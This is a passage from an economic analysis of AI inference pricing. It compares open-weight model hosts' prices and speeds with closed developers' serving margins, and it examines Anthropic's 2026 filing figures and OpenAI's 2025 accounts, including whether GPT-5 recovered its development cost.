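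A cloud company with large government contracts has more to lose from such a dispute than a start-up that sells only inference. The biggest American clouds were the slowest to offer K3, and smaller hosts went ahead, as we would expect if legal risk kept companies away. But the talks with Moonshot would have taken time even without the threats. According to Reuters, the two sides still disagreed in late August about how to split the revenue, who could see which data and how to check the number of tokens sold.

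Amazon added K3 to Bedrock on 21 September, eight weeks after the release, under a revenue-sharing agreement (吕, 2026, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*). Alibaba's cloud service made a similar deal. Databricks, another large American company, was also selling K3 by November. Microsoft's and Google's clouds were not among the nine providers that Artificial Analysis was then testing.

Security concerns can also bring customers to American hosts. Some companies won't send confidential data to a service that a Chinese company controls, but will use a Chinese model on American machines. These companies won't buy K3 from Moonshot whatever it charges, so an American host doesn't have to undercut Moonshot to win them. At least six of the eight hosts in the November speed tests are American, and those six charge the same price as Moonshot.

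The cost of serving K3 can't explain Amazon's eight-week delay. Amazon already had the chips, and its engineers had published instructions for running the model on them. Its customers could rent a B300 machine and run K3 themselves before Amazon had agreed on terms for selling it by the token.

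## What a host's price reveals about the cost of closed models

A host that charges $2.60 for a million output tokens probably spends less than $2.60 to produce them. Goedecke uses this kind of ceiling to estimate the margins of closed developers, and the estimate takes one line of arithmetic. If a closed model costs k times as much per token to serve as the host's model, then:

developer's serving margin ≥ 1 − (k × host's price) ÷ closed model's price

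If a host charges $1, a closed model is priced at $5 and k is 2, the closed model's margin is at least 60%. The value of k is unknown, and it covers every difference between the two services, including the size of the models, the speed of the answers, how heavily the machines are used and what each company pays for its chips.

If the host's costs are well below its price, the developer's margin is wider than the formula's minimum. If the host sells at a loss or sells a cut-down version of the model, the ceiling its price sets on cost is too low, and the formula overstates the margin. A host with idle chips may also charge far less than the full cost of serving, as long as its price covers the electricity.

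### What hosts sell under one name

Hosts that advertise the same open-weight model don't always provide the same service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses data from AI Ping, a Chinese service that gives customers access to 29 hosts, to compare hosts over the last three months of 2025. The paper combines logs of real requests with list prices, continuous speed measurements and test requests that checked how each host's interface behaved.

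Prices varied least, with most hosts charging within 5% of the developer's price for popular models. Speed varied far more, and the developer's service was not always the fastest. At some hosts with more than a million requests, fewer than 0.3% of responses were slow by AI Ping's standard, while at others with less traffic the share was close to 5%. Some hosts accepted shorter texts than others, so they couldn't be used for long documents. Some reported failed requests as successes with an empty answer, so a customer's program couldn't tell that they had failed.

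Li and colleagues then estimated what customers gain if software picks the host for each request. With routing, about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, a small model from Alibaba, cost 4,577 yuan, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, routing raised average output speed by about 90% over roughly a million requests. These are only two models, but they suggest that hosts of small models compete on price while hosts of large ones compete more on speed, as the hosts of Kimi K3 mostly do.

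Neither comparison tested whether the answers were equally good, so some of the saving on Qwen could come from hosts that run a cheaper version of the model. Several of the researchers also work for the company behind AI Ping, a conflict of interest they acknowledge.

The usual way to make a cheaper version of a model is to store its parameters less precisely. Rounding each parameter from eight bits to four halves the memory the model needs and lets the chips fetch the parameters in about half the time, so they can serve more customers. The rounding changes every parameter slightly and may make the answers worse.

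Precision probably explains little of the difference between DeepInfra's and SiliconFlow's prices for V4-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which labels some hosts by precision, lists the April version at a blended price of $0.59 from DeepInfra at four bits and $0.71 from SiliconFlow at eight bits. But according to DeepInfra's *Best DeepSeek V4 Pro API Providers (2026)* (2026), the company now serves the August version at eight bits for the same $0.59. The same guide warns that some V4-Pro offers on OpenRouter don't state their precision. Hosts of K3 have less to gain from reducing precision because Moonshot already publishes most of that model at four bits.

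Artificial Analysis has also tested whether hosts of K3 give equally good answers. It sends each host the same questions, on using software tools, difficult academic problems and long documents, and reports their scores as percentages of a reference service's score. *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists Moonshot's own service at 100% and the ten independent hosts at between 95% and 101%. An exact copy can't really be better than the original, so gaps of a point or two are probably chance. Makora, which charges a third of Moonshot's input price, scored 99%. Among the hosts tested, a lower price didn't mean a noticeably worse model. An anonymous offer at an unstated precision is a much weaker basis for estimating costs than a tested host's price.

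### Whether hosts' prices cover their costs

Many hosts seem to copy the developer's prices instead of basing prices on their own costs. In DeepInfra's comparison, five of the six independent hosts of V4-Pro charge exactly DeepSeek's peak rates, $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output. These five companies have different chips and contracts, so their costs can't all be the same to the cent.

Hosts of Kimi K3 also often match the developer's price, though with more exceptions than among the hosts in the speed tests. OpenRouter's page for the model, *MoonshotAI*, listed 28 offers from 19 providers in November. Thirteen had Moonshot's output price of $15, nine were higher and six were lower. One host charged $0.276 for input, $0.13 for cached input and $9.60 for output. That comes to $1.11 per million tokens in the usual 7:2:1 mix, less than half of Moonshot's $2.31. This host handled 13% of the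 tokens, so customers were using the offer.

The developer's own price can be misleading in the other direction. Before DeepSeek raised its prices in August, its blended price for V4-Pro was $0.18, while the cheapest independent host charged $0.59, according to Artificial Analysis. Goedecke's figure of 87 cents per million output tokens was DeepSeek's own price. DeepInfra's price of $2.60 is a better starting point. Using that price for V4-Pro, Opus 5.5 costs 7.7 times as much per output token, instead of 23 times.

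DeepInfra charges $13 to process eight million new input tokens and generate a million output tokens with V4-Pro. Based on SemiAnalysis' tests, that work costs about $4.11 on a moderately crowded rack with chips rented at $10 an hour. A rack running at that rate all day would have a 68% margin, and the host would break even with the rack 32% full. If the host owned its chips at a very large cloud company's cost, the work would cost only $0.77. We don't know which chips DeepInfra uses or how busy they are, but its price leaves a lot of room for ordinary inefficiency.

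The older trillion-parameter Kimi models leave a smaller margin. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.32 to $0.39 per million tokens on H200 chips that cost their owner $1.22 an hour each. At Moonshot's prices for K2.6, the same mix of eight input tokens to one output token brings in $1.29, a margin of 70% to 75%. But a host that rents H200s, even with its machines full, breaks even at a rent of about $4 to $5 an hour. The data company Ornn put the going rate at $6.53 in November. A host with an old contract at a lower rate could therefore make money on K2.6 at a price that would lose money for a newcomer using the same chips.

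Sacra estimates margins of about 50% for Fireworks and 45% for Together, which suggests that the larger American hosts cover their costs, though by less than these full-rack calculations imply. The estimates are for whole companies, and nearly all of Fireworks' tokens come from customised models, so we can infer little about the public price of K3 from Fireworks' margin. Some Chinese hosts lost money in 2025, so a low price from one of them may be subsidised.

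Investors can cover a host's losses even if it has no research business. DeepInfra's $107 million funding round would be enough to run ten rented racks at a loss for just over two years, with each rack selling only 50 billion K3 tokens a month. This doesn't show that DeepInfra is selling at a loss, but a few months of low prices from a newly funded host are poor evidence of low costs. Several hosts charging similar prices for a year would be much better evidence.

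Customers' behaviour gives hosts little reason to sell below cost. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used daily price changes on OpenRouter to estimate that when a host cuts a model's price by 1%, customers buy just over 1% more tokens from it (an elasticity just above one). A host that cuts its price by 10% therefore sells about 11% more tokens and earns almost the same revenue, but has to pay to produce the extra tokens.

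In standard theory, a profit-maximising seller sets its margin over marginal cost, as a share of price, at one divided by the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 gives a margin of 50%, close to Sacra's estimates. An elasticity of 1.1 would give 91%, which is hard to believe for a product with this many sellers. The estimate covers reactions over days. Customers probably switch more over months, which would make the long-run elasticity higher. Still, the estimate helps explain how prices can stay well above cost with ten or more hosts.

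Demirer and colleagues also found that prices for the same open-weight model vary widely across hosts and that faster hosts charge more. The number of hosts and other inference providers on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. The new companies presumably expected to make money at close to current prices, although investors have misjudged this before.

### Traffic and cache reuse

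A large developer should be able to serve a given model at least as cheaply as a host because it has far more customers to fill its machines. If use-based charges made up 79% of the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in May, and customers paid an average of $2.94 per million tokens, Anthropic was processing about a thousand trillion tokens a month. This estimate is very rough, since prices and the mix of tokens were different then. But the rented rack in the K3 example could handle about 540 billion tokens a month, so Anthropic would have had enough work for well over a thousand such racks.

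Size also helps a developer keep its hardware busy throughout the day. Requests through AI Ping were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m., and 89% came from inside China. A host with customers in one country pays for hardware that is underused during the quiet hours, while a developer with customers on every continent has fewer quiet hours.

The advantage shrinks once a host has filled its racks, because a second full rack is no cheaper to run than the first. A developer that has to rent extra chips at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, may pay more per chip-hour than a host. Paying twice as much per chip-hour doubles k even if the model is the same.

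Cache reuse depends less on size than one might expect. On OpenRouter's page, the share of K3 input served from the cache ranges from zero to 96% across offers. Two offers charge the same prices per million tokens, at $3 for input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. The first served 95.9% of its input from the cache, and customers paid an average of $0.41 per million input tokens. The second served 27.6% from the cache, and customers paid an average of $2.25. At those averages, a request with 101,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 5.7 cents on the first and 24 cents on the second.

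The offer with the best cache reuse was also the busiest, with a fifth of the tokens. But small hosts can achieve high reuse too, and reuse probably depends largely on whether a customer's next request reaches the machine that holds the stored text. DeepInfra reports a cache hit rate of 98.3% on V4-Pro in Artificial Analysis' tests. DeepSeek's published rate for early 2025 was 56%, though its customers then were mostly chatting rather than running agents.

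Differences in cache prices and hit rates make it hard to name the cheapest host. DeepInfra has the lowest blended price for V4-Pro in its own comparison table, but it was the second most expensive of eight providers per finished task in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, at $2.98. DeepSeek cost $1.77 and Baseten $4.95. The tasks reread a lot of cached text, and DeepInfra charges $0.10 per million cached tokens, while several others charge $0.044. A host's caching can also change quickly. Nebius cost $13.43 per task in mid-November, when its cache hit rate was 55%, and $1.85 in Artificial Analysis' later results.

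### The range of margins

V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, can serve as the reference model. DeepInfra's own blended price of $0.59 is the lowest standard price in its comparison table. Novita's eight-bit offer on OpenRouter is cheaper, at about $0.52, and using it would raise the minimum margins by up to ten percentage points. The next table applies the formula to three closed models, using DeepInfra's price and the closed models' list prices in the 7:2:1 mix. If cost rises in proportion to active parameters and nothing else differs, the three margin columns correspond to closed models with about 49, 98 and 196 billion active parameters.

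| Closed model | Blended price | Minimum margin, same serving cost as V4-Pro | Minimum margin, twice the cost | Minimum margin, four times the cost | Cost multiple at which the minimum is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.94 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5.74 | 90% | 79% | 59% | 9.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $5.88 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 10.0 |

The result changes little with the mix of tokens, provided we choose a host that suits that mix. The agent request priced earlier costs 4.5 cents on Opus 5.5 and just under 1 cent on V4-Pro at a host that charges $0.044 for cached input. These prices give minimum margins of 78%, 57% and 14%.

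Using K3 as the reference model gives a similar answer. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, about twice as many as V4-Pro, so its price should be about $1.18 if prices follow active parameters. The cheapest busy offer on OpenRouter is $1.11. At that price, Anthropic's minimum margin on Opus 5.5 is 62% if Opus 5.5 costs the same to serve as K3. Using Moonshot's own price of $2.31, the minimum would be only 21%, because that price includes more profit for the seller.

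Large customers negotiate discounts, and if Anthropic collects 25% less than its list prices on average, the minimum margins for Opus 5.5 fall to 73%, 46% and −7%. But DeepInfra presumably doesn't sell at cost. If its margin is 45%, like Together's, serving V4-Pro costs about $0.32 per million tokens, and Opus would still have a 56% margin at list prices even if it cost four times as much to serve.

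This comparison fails if the closed model is very unlike the open one. The LessWrong post that guessed at the size of Opus 4.8 gave it 650 billion active parameters, 13 times as many as V4-Pro. If Opus 5.5 were as large, the ceiling on its cost would be $7.80 per million tokens, more than twice its price. A host's price then couldn't show whether Anthropic makes or loses money. DeepInfra charges more than three times the cost that SemiAnalysis' tests imply for a busy rented rack and 17 times the cost on owned chips, so a ceiling based on its price can be far above the real cost. This is why the post could combine such a large model with gross margins of more than 80%.

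The comparison also fails for GPT-6 Luna, which sells for less than a seventh of V4-Pro's price and is almost certainly a much smaller model. The method works only when there is a good independent reason to think two models are alike, and for closed models there rarely is.

### What economists have found

Economists mostly compare open and closed models by ability, which avoids having to guess at their size. Demirer and colleagues matched the prices of 152 models in December 2025 to their scores on Artificial Analysis' index. With the score and several other features held constant, open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), the version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, puts the difference at about 90%.

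Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, reached a similar result from OpenRouter's data. Closed models were priced at six times as much as open ones on average, yet took about 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue. They use hosts' prices to estimate the marginal cost of inference, because a host pays for computing but not for the model. If closed models cost the same to serve as open ones, charging six times as much implies a margin of 83%.

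Models of equal ability don't necessarily cost the same to serve, but matching them by ability may help show which costs more. Interconnects argues that the best closed developers will always make the most efficient models for a given level of ability, since they can design the model, the software and the hardware setup together. If so, a closed model should cost no more to serve than an open one with the same score, and the 83% would be a minimum for closed models that open ones have already matched.

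The price gap is much smaller for the best models on sale. At launch, K3.1 Pro scored within three points of Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index. DeepInfra sells K3.1 Pro for about $1.46 in the usual mix, 5% less than Moonshot does. Opus 5.5 costs only twice as much, which implies a minimum margin of 50%. The 90% discounts of 2025 are outdated evidence about Anthropic's present margins, because open-weight models were smaller then and their developers charged less.

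Nagle and Yue were puzzled that customers kept paying for closed models when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. They calculated that switching in those cases would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $24.8 billion across the market in 2025, though they extrapolated from a platform with less than 1% of that market. Their possible explanations include the trouble of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models. Benchmarks may also miss something that customers care about, in which case the 83% margin comes from comparing models that were not equally capable. The pattern has largely disappeared on OpenRouter, where open-weight models now handle more than two thirds of tokens.

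There is less agreement about how competitive the market is. Du measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026 as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but it is still highly concentrated under the 2023 American merger guidelines, which lowered the threshold for that category to 1,800. A few large sellers can keep prices above cost for longer than the simple commodity argument implies.

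Part of the gap between closed and open prices also pays for training. Du compared 18 models and found that doubling the training cost was associated with an inference price about 35% higher. This is only weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and training cost explains only 22% of the variation in price, but it fits the view that developers recover some of their research spending through token prices.

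The margin a developer needs depends on what its investors expect. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates the sales that would justify the prices investors paid in 2026, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. If investors want a return of 15% a year and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash, the companies need yearly revenue of $1.32 trillion and $1.47 trillion respectively in ten years' time. With a 10% return and a cash margin of 40%, they need $347 billion and $386 billion. Peterson's cash margin is what remains after all costs, including training, staff, taxes and new data centres. A developer with a serving margin of 60% could therefore reach 40% only if its costs other than serving took no more than a fifth of revenue.

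## What the companies' accounts show

Estimates based on prices leave a wide range of possible margins, because outsiders have to guess how large closed models are and what their developers pay for chips. A developer's accounts make both guesses unnecessary. Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares. That filing covered the period up to June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks and estimates.

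### Anthropic's results by quarter

The table gives unaudited 2026 results in billions of dollars, mostly from Sacra and from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

| | First quarter | Second quarter | First half | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure expense | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.82 | $1.72 |
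| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −4% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −12% | 19% | 10% | 15% |
| Cash from operations | – | – | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Net loss | – | – | 80.7 | 23.3 |

Some of these figures come from simple arithmetic, such as subtracting the second quarter from the first half or multiplying revenue by a reported margin. The adjusted results exclude shares awarded to staff and non-cash contributions to charity.

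In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for research and training. This is the strongest evidence for the second step of the argument, from a serving margin to a profitable company. But in the third quarter, revenue grew 47% while computing costs grew 78%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing described earlier and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations to charity. The donation charge is unrelated to running models. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, even with share awards counted as a cost.

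The short-term computing is a real cost of doing business, though perhaps a temporary one. Three-year contracts cost roughly half as much as the shortest ones. If Anthropic had paid half as much for the same capacity, it would have saved $2.5 billion and made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion despite the donation charge. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online.

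The critic Ed Zitron had predicted a result like the third quarter's. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, a post in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he argued that the second-quarter profit, which had leaked to the press before the filing, depended on two months of unusually cheap computing. At full rates, he wrote, Anthropic's costs would again rise in line with its revenue.

He was right that the operating profit would not last once computing became more expensive. But over a longer period, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its computing costs. In the first nine months of 2025 it took in $2.5 billion and spent $4.4 billion on computing. In the same months of 2026 it took in $33.2 billion, about thirteen times as much, and spent $18.8 billion on computing, a little more than four times as much.

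Anthropic's cash flow looks better than its profits. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025. Part of the difference comes from share awards and donation charges, which count as expenses but use no cash. The company spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half, because it rents nearly all its computing.

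Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centres that other companies operate, and that chips and similar equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Buying chips counts as investment, so it doesn't reduce operating cash flow as rent does. Anthropic's future operating cash flow will therefore look better than if it had kept renting, and anyone comparing years will need to subtract the chip spending too.

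### Why the net loss passed $100 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104.0 billion, about three times its revenue, but its operating loss was $1.3 billion. Almost all of the difference, $94.3 billion, came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 on a note that converts into 10 shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the shares rise to $30, the note is worth $300. The company has to record the extra $200 it owes as a loss, although it has paid out no cash and its business may be doing well. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and the value of its notes rose too.

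The same entry appears with the opposite sign in investors' accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly on its preferred stock in Anthropic. The losses matter somewhat to Anthropic's other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of a more valuable company, but they don't measure what it costs to serve or train a model.

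People reading the same filing therefore disagree about whether Anthropic is profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. He adds that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* for the Associated Press, calls it unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Both descriptions are correct, but the operating result is more useful than either for judging whether frontier AI is profitable, because it includes the cost of training and leaves out the revaluation of notes.

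### What the 85% margin measures

The 85% that SemiAnalysis calls Anthropic's "inference gross margin" also appears in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from the technology news site The Information. This figure is almost certainly the serving margin.

The serving margin can't be calculated from the table's ratio of revenue to computing expense, because that expense includes research and training. If a firm has revenue of 100 and spends 20 on serving and 80 on training, the ratio is 1. If it cuts training to 30, the ratio rises to 2, but the serving margin stays at 80%.

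*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from about $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08. The rise could reflect cheaper serving, higher revenue from the same chips, or research that grew more slowly than sales. The fall to $1.72 in the third quarter is just as hard to interpret.

Downing reports that less than a third of the computing bill went on serving customers. The next table uses that figure to give a better estimate of how Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 divides up.

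| | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | 100% |
| Computing to serve customers | At most $3.0 billion | At most 18% |
| Computing for research and training | At least $6.0 billion | At least 37% |
| Staff, marketing and all other running costs | $8.0 billion | 49% |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | 4% |

The serving margin was therefore at least 82%. A margin of 85% would be consistent with this, since serving would then have cost $2.4 billion, or 27% of the computing bill.

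The margin could change a little depending on how Anthropic classifies computing for free users. If the serving cost excludes that computing, and it took up another tenth of the bill, the margin including it would be 76%.

The third-quarter margin would still have been 57% even if serving had cost the full $3.0 billion in the second quarter and all of the $4.3 billion increase in the computing bill had gone to serving. That is close to the worst case, since it assumes that research used no more computing than before. The true figure is probably much closer to 85%.

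These numbers show that Anthropic's customers pay several times what it costs to serve them, which is the first step of the argument. They also suggest that the comparisons with hosts were about right. If serving took 18% of the blended price of Opus 5.5, it would cost about $0.53 per million tokens, slightly less than the $0.59 that DeepInfra charges for V4-Pro. The comparison is rough because the 18% is an average over all of Anthropic's models and subscriptions in an earlier period, but it is evidence against the guess that Opus costs many times as much to run as the large open-weight models.

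SemiAnalysis's other figures measure different things. 许 quotes its analysts as putting the "compute margin" at 41%. That probably subtracts the whole computing bill, since it is close to the share of revenue Anthropic kept after computing costs, which was 45% in the first half and 42% in the third quarter. The analysts also said that 40 cents of each additional dollar of revenue was becoming operating profit, and that a company that sustained this would match or beat the big cloud companies.

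That was a fair description of the second quarter. Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and the operating result improved by $2.6 billion, or 39% of the added revenue. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by another $5.4 billion, but the operating result worsened by $1.5 billion. The adjusted result improved, but by only about 6% of the added revenue.

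### What price cuts cost Anthropic

Nolan reports that Anthropic said lower prices on new model versions, together with contract discounts, took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters.

Without the price cuts, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the cuts reduced it by about $600 million, or 3.4%. At that rate, prices would fall by 13% a year. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a fixed level of ability was falling 13-fold a year, so the steep declines that started the argument have very little to do with what Anthropic collects. The $600 million doesn't include the effect of customers moving to cheaper or more expensive models, so the average price per token may have changed by more or less than 3.4%.

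A price cut of 3.4% can noticeably reduce profit when a company's operating margin is small. If Anthropic had collected the extra $600 million at the same cost, its adjusted operating margin would have been about 18%, compared with the 15% it reported and 19% in the second quarter. This estimate ignores any extra use that the lower prices encouraged, and the $5.0 billion of short-term computing reduced the margin more than the price cut did. The fourth-quarter accounts will show the effect of later cuts, including November's reduction from $50 to $40 per million output tokens for the Fable models.

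Those who think competition will erode the margin can point to this as an early sign. But existing customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as they had a year earlier, which they probably would not have done if they were about to switch to cheap open-weight models.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI does not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027, according to Ortutay, so it has no prospectus to compare with Anthropic's for 2026. Cape Fear Advisors discuss OpenAI's results for 2025, which Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. The table compares those results with Anthropic's for the first nine months of 2026.

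| | OpenAI, all of 2025 | Anthropic, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Running costs | $34.0 billion | $34.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $20.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Operating margin | −160% | −4% |
| Net loss | $60.4 billion | $104.0 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic spent almost the same amount, but Anthropic had two and a half times OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic still had the larger net loss because its notes rose more in value. OpenAI also had roughly $40 billion of charges excluded from its operating results, which Cape Fear Advisors attributes to the same kind of revaluation.

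The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, since the periods differ. Anthropic's computing bill alone was larger than its revenue in 2025.

OpenAI's accounts count against the second step of the argument. The company had a positive serving margin in 2025 and still spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Sevilla and colleagues cite a reported margin of 33% on inference computing for the year, which implies that serving cost about $8.8 billion. They also estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development. Their figures come from different sources than the leaked accounts, so the two don't match exactly, but research alone probably cost more than the company's revenue.

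The accounts support the first step more strongly than a margin of 33% suggests. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on serving paying users. If the cost of serving free users counts as advertising, the margin on paid use was about 66%. Some of that margin may come from Microsoft's reported discount on computing. Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest computing supplier and one of its investors, so it has reasons to charge something other than the market price. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on delivering its service.

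Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's serving margin at 40% in 2024, when the company had revenue of $4 billion and spent $2.4 billion on inference and hosting, and at 33% a year later. Anthropic's margin rose from about 40% in 2025 to more than 80% in the first half of 2026. Both companies were cutting the price of a given level of ability throughout, so margins can grow or shrink while prices fall.

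SemiAnalysis's analysts disagreed about OpenAI's prospects, according to 许. Some argued that a company without the best model has to compete on price for a long time and accept a smaller market share at a lower margin. Others thought OpenAI's sales force, its long contracts and customers' habit of using several models would protect it.

### Whether GPT-5 earned back its cost

Sevilla and colleagues' study of GPT-5 remains the most detailed public attempt to follow one model from development to replacement. OpenAI's finances are known only for the whole company, so the researchers counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from the model's release on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. That included ChatGPT subscriptions and older models such as GPT-4o.

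They built up each figure from public reports:

- **Revenue, about $6 billion.** OpenAI had its first month above $1 billion in July and ended the year at about $1.7 billion a month, which gives an average of close to $1.5 billion over the four months.
- **Inference computing, about $4 billion.** They took the $8.8 billion for the year, assigned a share in proportion to revenue, and added $200 million for servers and networking.
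- **Staff, about $1.2 billion.** Salaries and benefits came to only about $0.2 billion. The rest was shares, of which OpenAI awarded $6 billion over the year. They assumed that 40% of staff costs went on running models rather than on research, the same split as for computing.
- **Sales and marketing, about $0.5 billion.** They scaled up the 2024 figure in line with revenue and left out the computing for free users, which they had already counted.
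- **Legal, office and administrative costs, about $0.2 billion.**

The analysis leaves out OpenAI's video app, Sora 2, which may have cost another $250 million to run over its life, because that amount was judged too small to change the result. It also leaves out the revaluation of investors' stakes and the cost of buying other companies, since neither affects the cost of running a model.

They published a margin after inference computing and a margin after all costs except research. The other margins in the next table follow from their figures. The last column compares what is left with their $5 billion estimate of GPT-5's development cost.

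| Costs subtracted from revenue | Margin | Left from $6 billion | Share of $5 billion recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference computing for paying users only | About 65% | $3.9 billion | 78% |
| All inference computing | About 30% | About $2 billion | About 40% |
| All inference computing and Microsoft's share of revenue | About 10% | $0.6 billion | 12% |
| Inference computing, staff, marketing and administration | About −5% | −$0.3 billion | None |
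| All of these and Microsoft's share of revenue | About −25% | −$1.5 billion | None |

Microsoft receives about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, though neither company has confirmed the rate. The study excludes this share from its main estimates, treating it as a division of profit between the two companies rather than a cost of running models. Microsoft also pays some revenue back to OpenAI.

GPT-5 does not recover its development cost on any line of the table, even the favorable one that ignores free users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate the margin after all inference computing at 25% to 45%. Even at 45%, OpenAI would have kept $2.7 billion, a little over half of what it needed to recover that cost.

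The $5 billion research cost is the weakest number in the calculation. It is a third of the year's research spending, covering the four months between OpenAI's release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April 2025 and its release of GPT-5. We can avoid dividing research spending between models by asking how low the cost would have to be for GPT-5 to recover it. With all inference computing subtracted from revenue, it could be at most about $2 billion, or roughly seven weeks of OpenAI's research spending, which is hard to defend as a flagship model's share.

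The other constraint was how long GPT-5 stayed competitive. At $2 billion every four months, OpenAI would have needed ten months, but according to the study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's underlying model within three months.

Epoch AI doesn't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because a model that loses money can attract customers, help to raise funds and teach the developer how to build the next one. It points to Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023, and estimates that advertising could add $2 billion to $15 billion to OpenAI's yearly revenue. Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

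### The same test for Anthropic

Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of the test, although they don't cover individual models separately. In the first half of 2026, the company had at least $13.3 billion left after paying for the computing that served its customers. It had at least $5.3 billion left after also paying all its other running costs except research computing.

The models Anthropic sold in those months came largely out of research in 2025. Its computing bill that year was about $7.4 billion. If its serving margin was 40%, as it projected that December, about $2.8 billion of the bill went to serving customers and the remaining $4.6 billion to research and training. Anthropic therefore earned back a year's spending on research computing in about six months of selling these models.

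This leaves out the salaries of researchers in 2025. But the $5.3 billion remained after the company paid its larger 2026 staff, so the omission probably doesn't reverse the result. Some of the models on sale in the spring also relied partly on research done in early 2026, which would raise their cost.

The third-quarter result is less certain. On the same basis, excluding the donation charge, Anthropic cleared about $8.7 billion if its serving margin was still 85%, or about $4.0 billion at the worst-case margin of 57%. These sales had to cover the first half's research computing, which cost between $6.0 billion and $8.9 billion. Anthropic may have recovered that cost in one quarter, or it may have needed two or three.

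According to 许, SemiAnalysis's analysts said that about 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. Anthropic's models go out of date about as quickly as OpenAI's, but the companies differ in how much of each dollar of revenue they keep after paying to serve their models. OpenAI kept about 30 cents in late 2025 and spent a large part of the rest on users who paid nothing.

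Amodei's claim that each model makes money therefore holds for Anthropic in 2026, as far as the accounts can show. But its training costs rose by much less than the tenfold increase in his examples. Anthropic spent at least $6.0 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $12 billion, which is about 2.6 times the 2025 figure. The company came close to breaking even because revenue grew much faster than research spending.

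### Commitments to buy computing

Anthropic's contracts suggest that its research and serving costs will both grow quickly. By early November the company had agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
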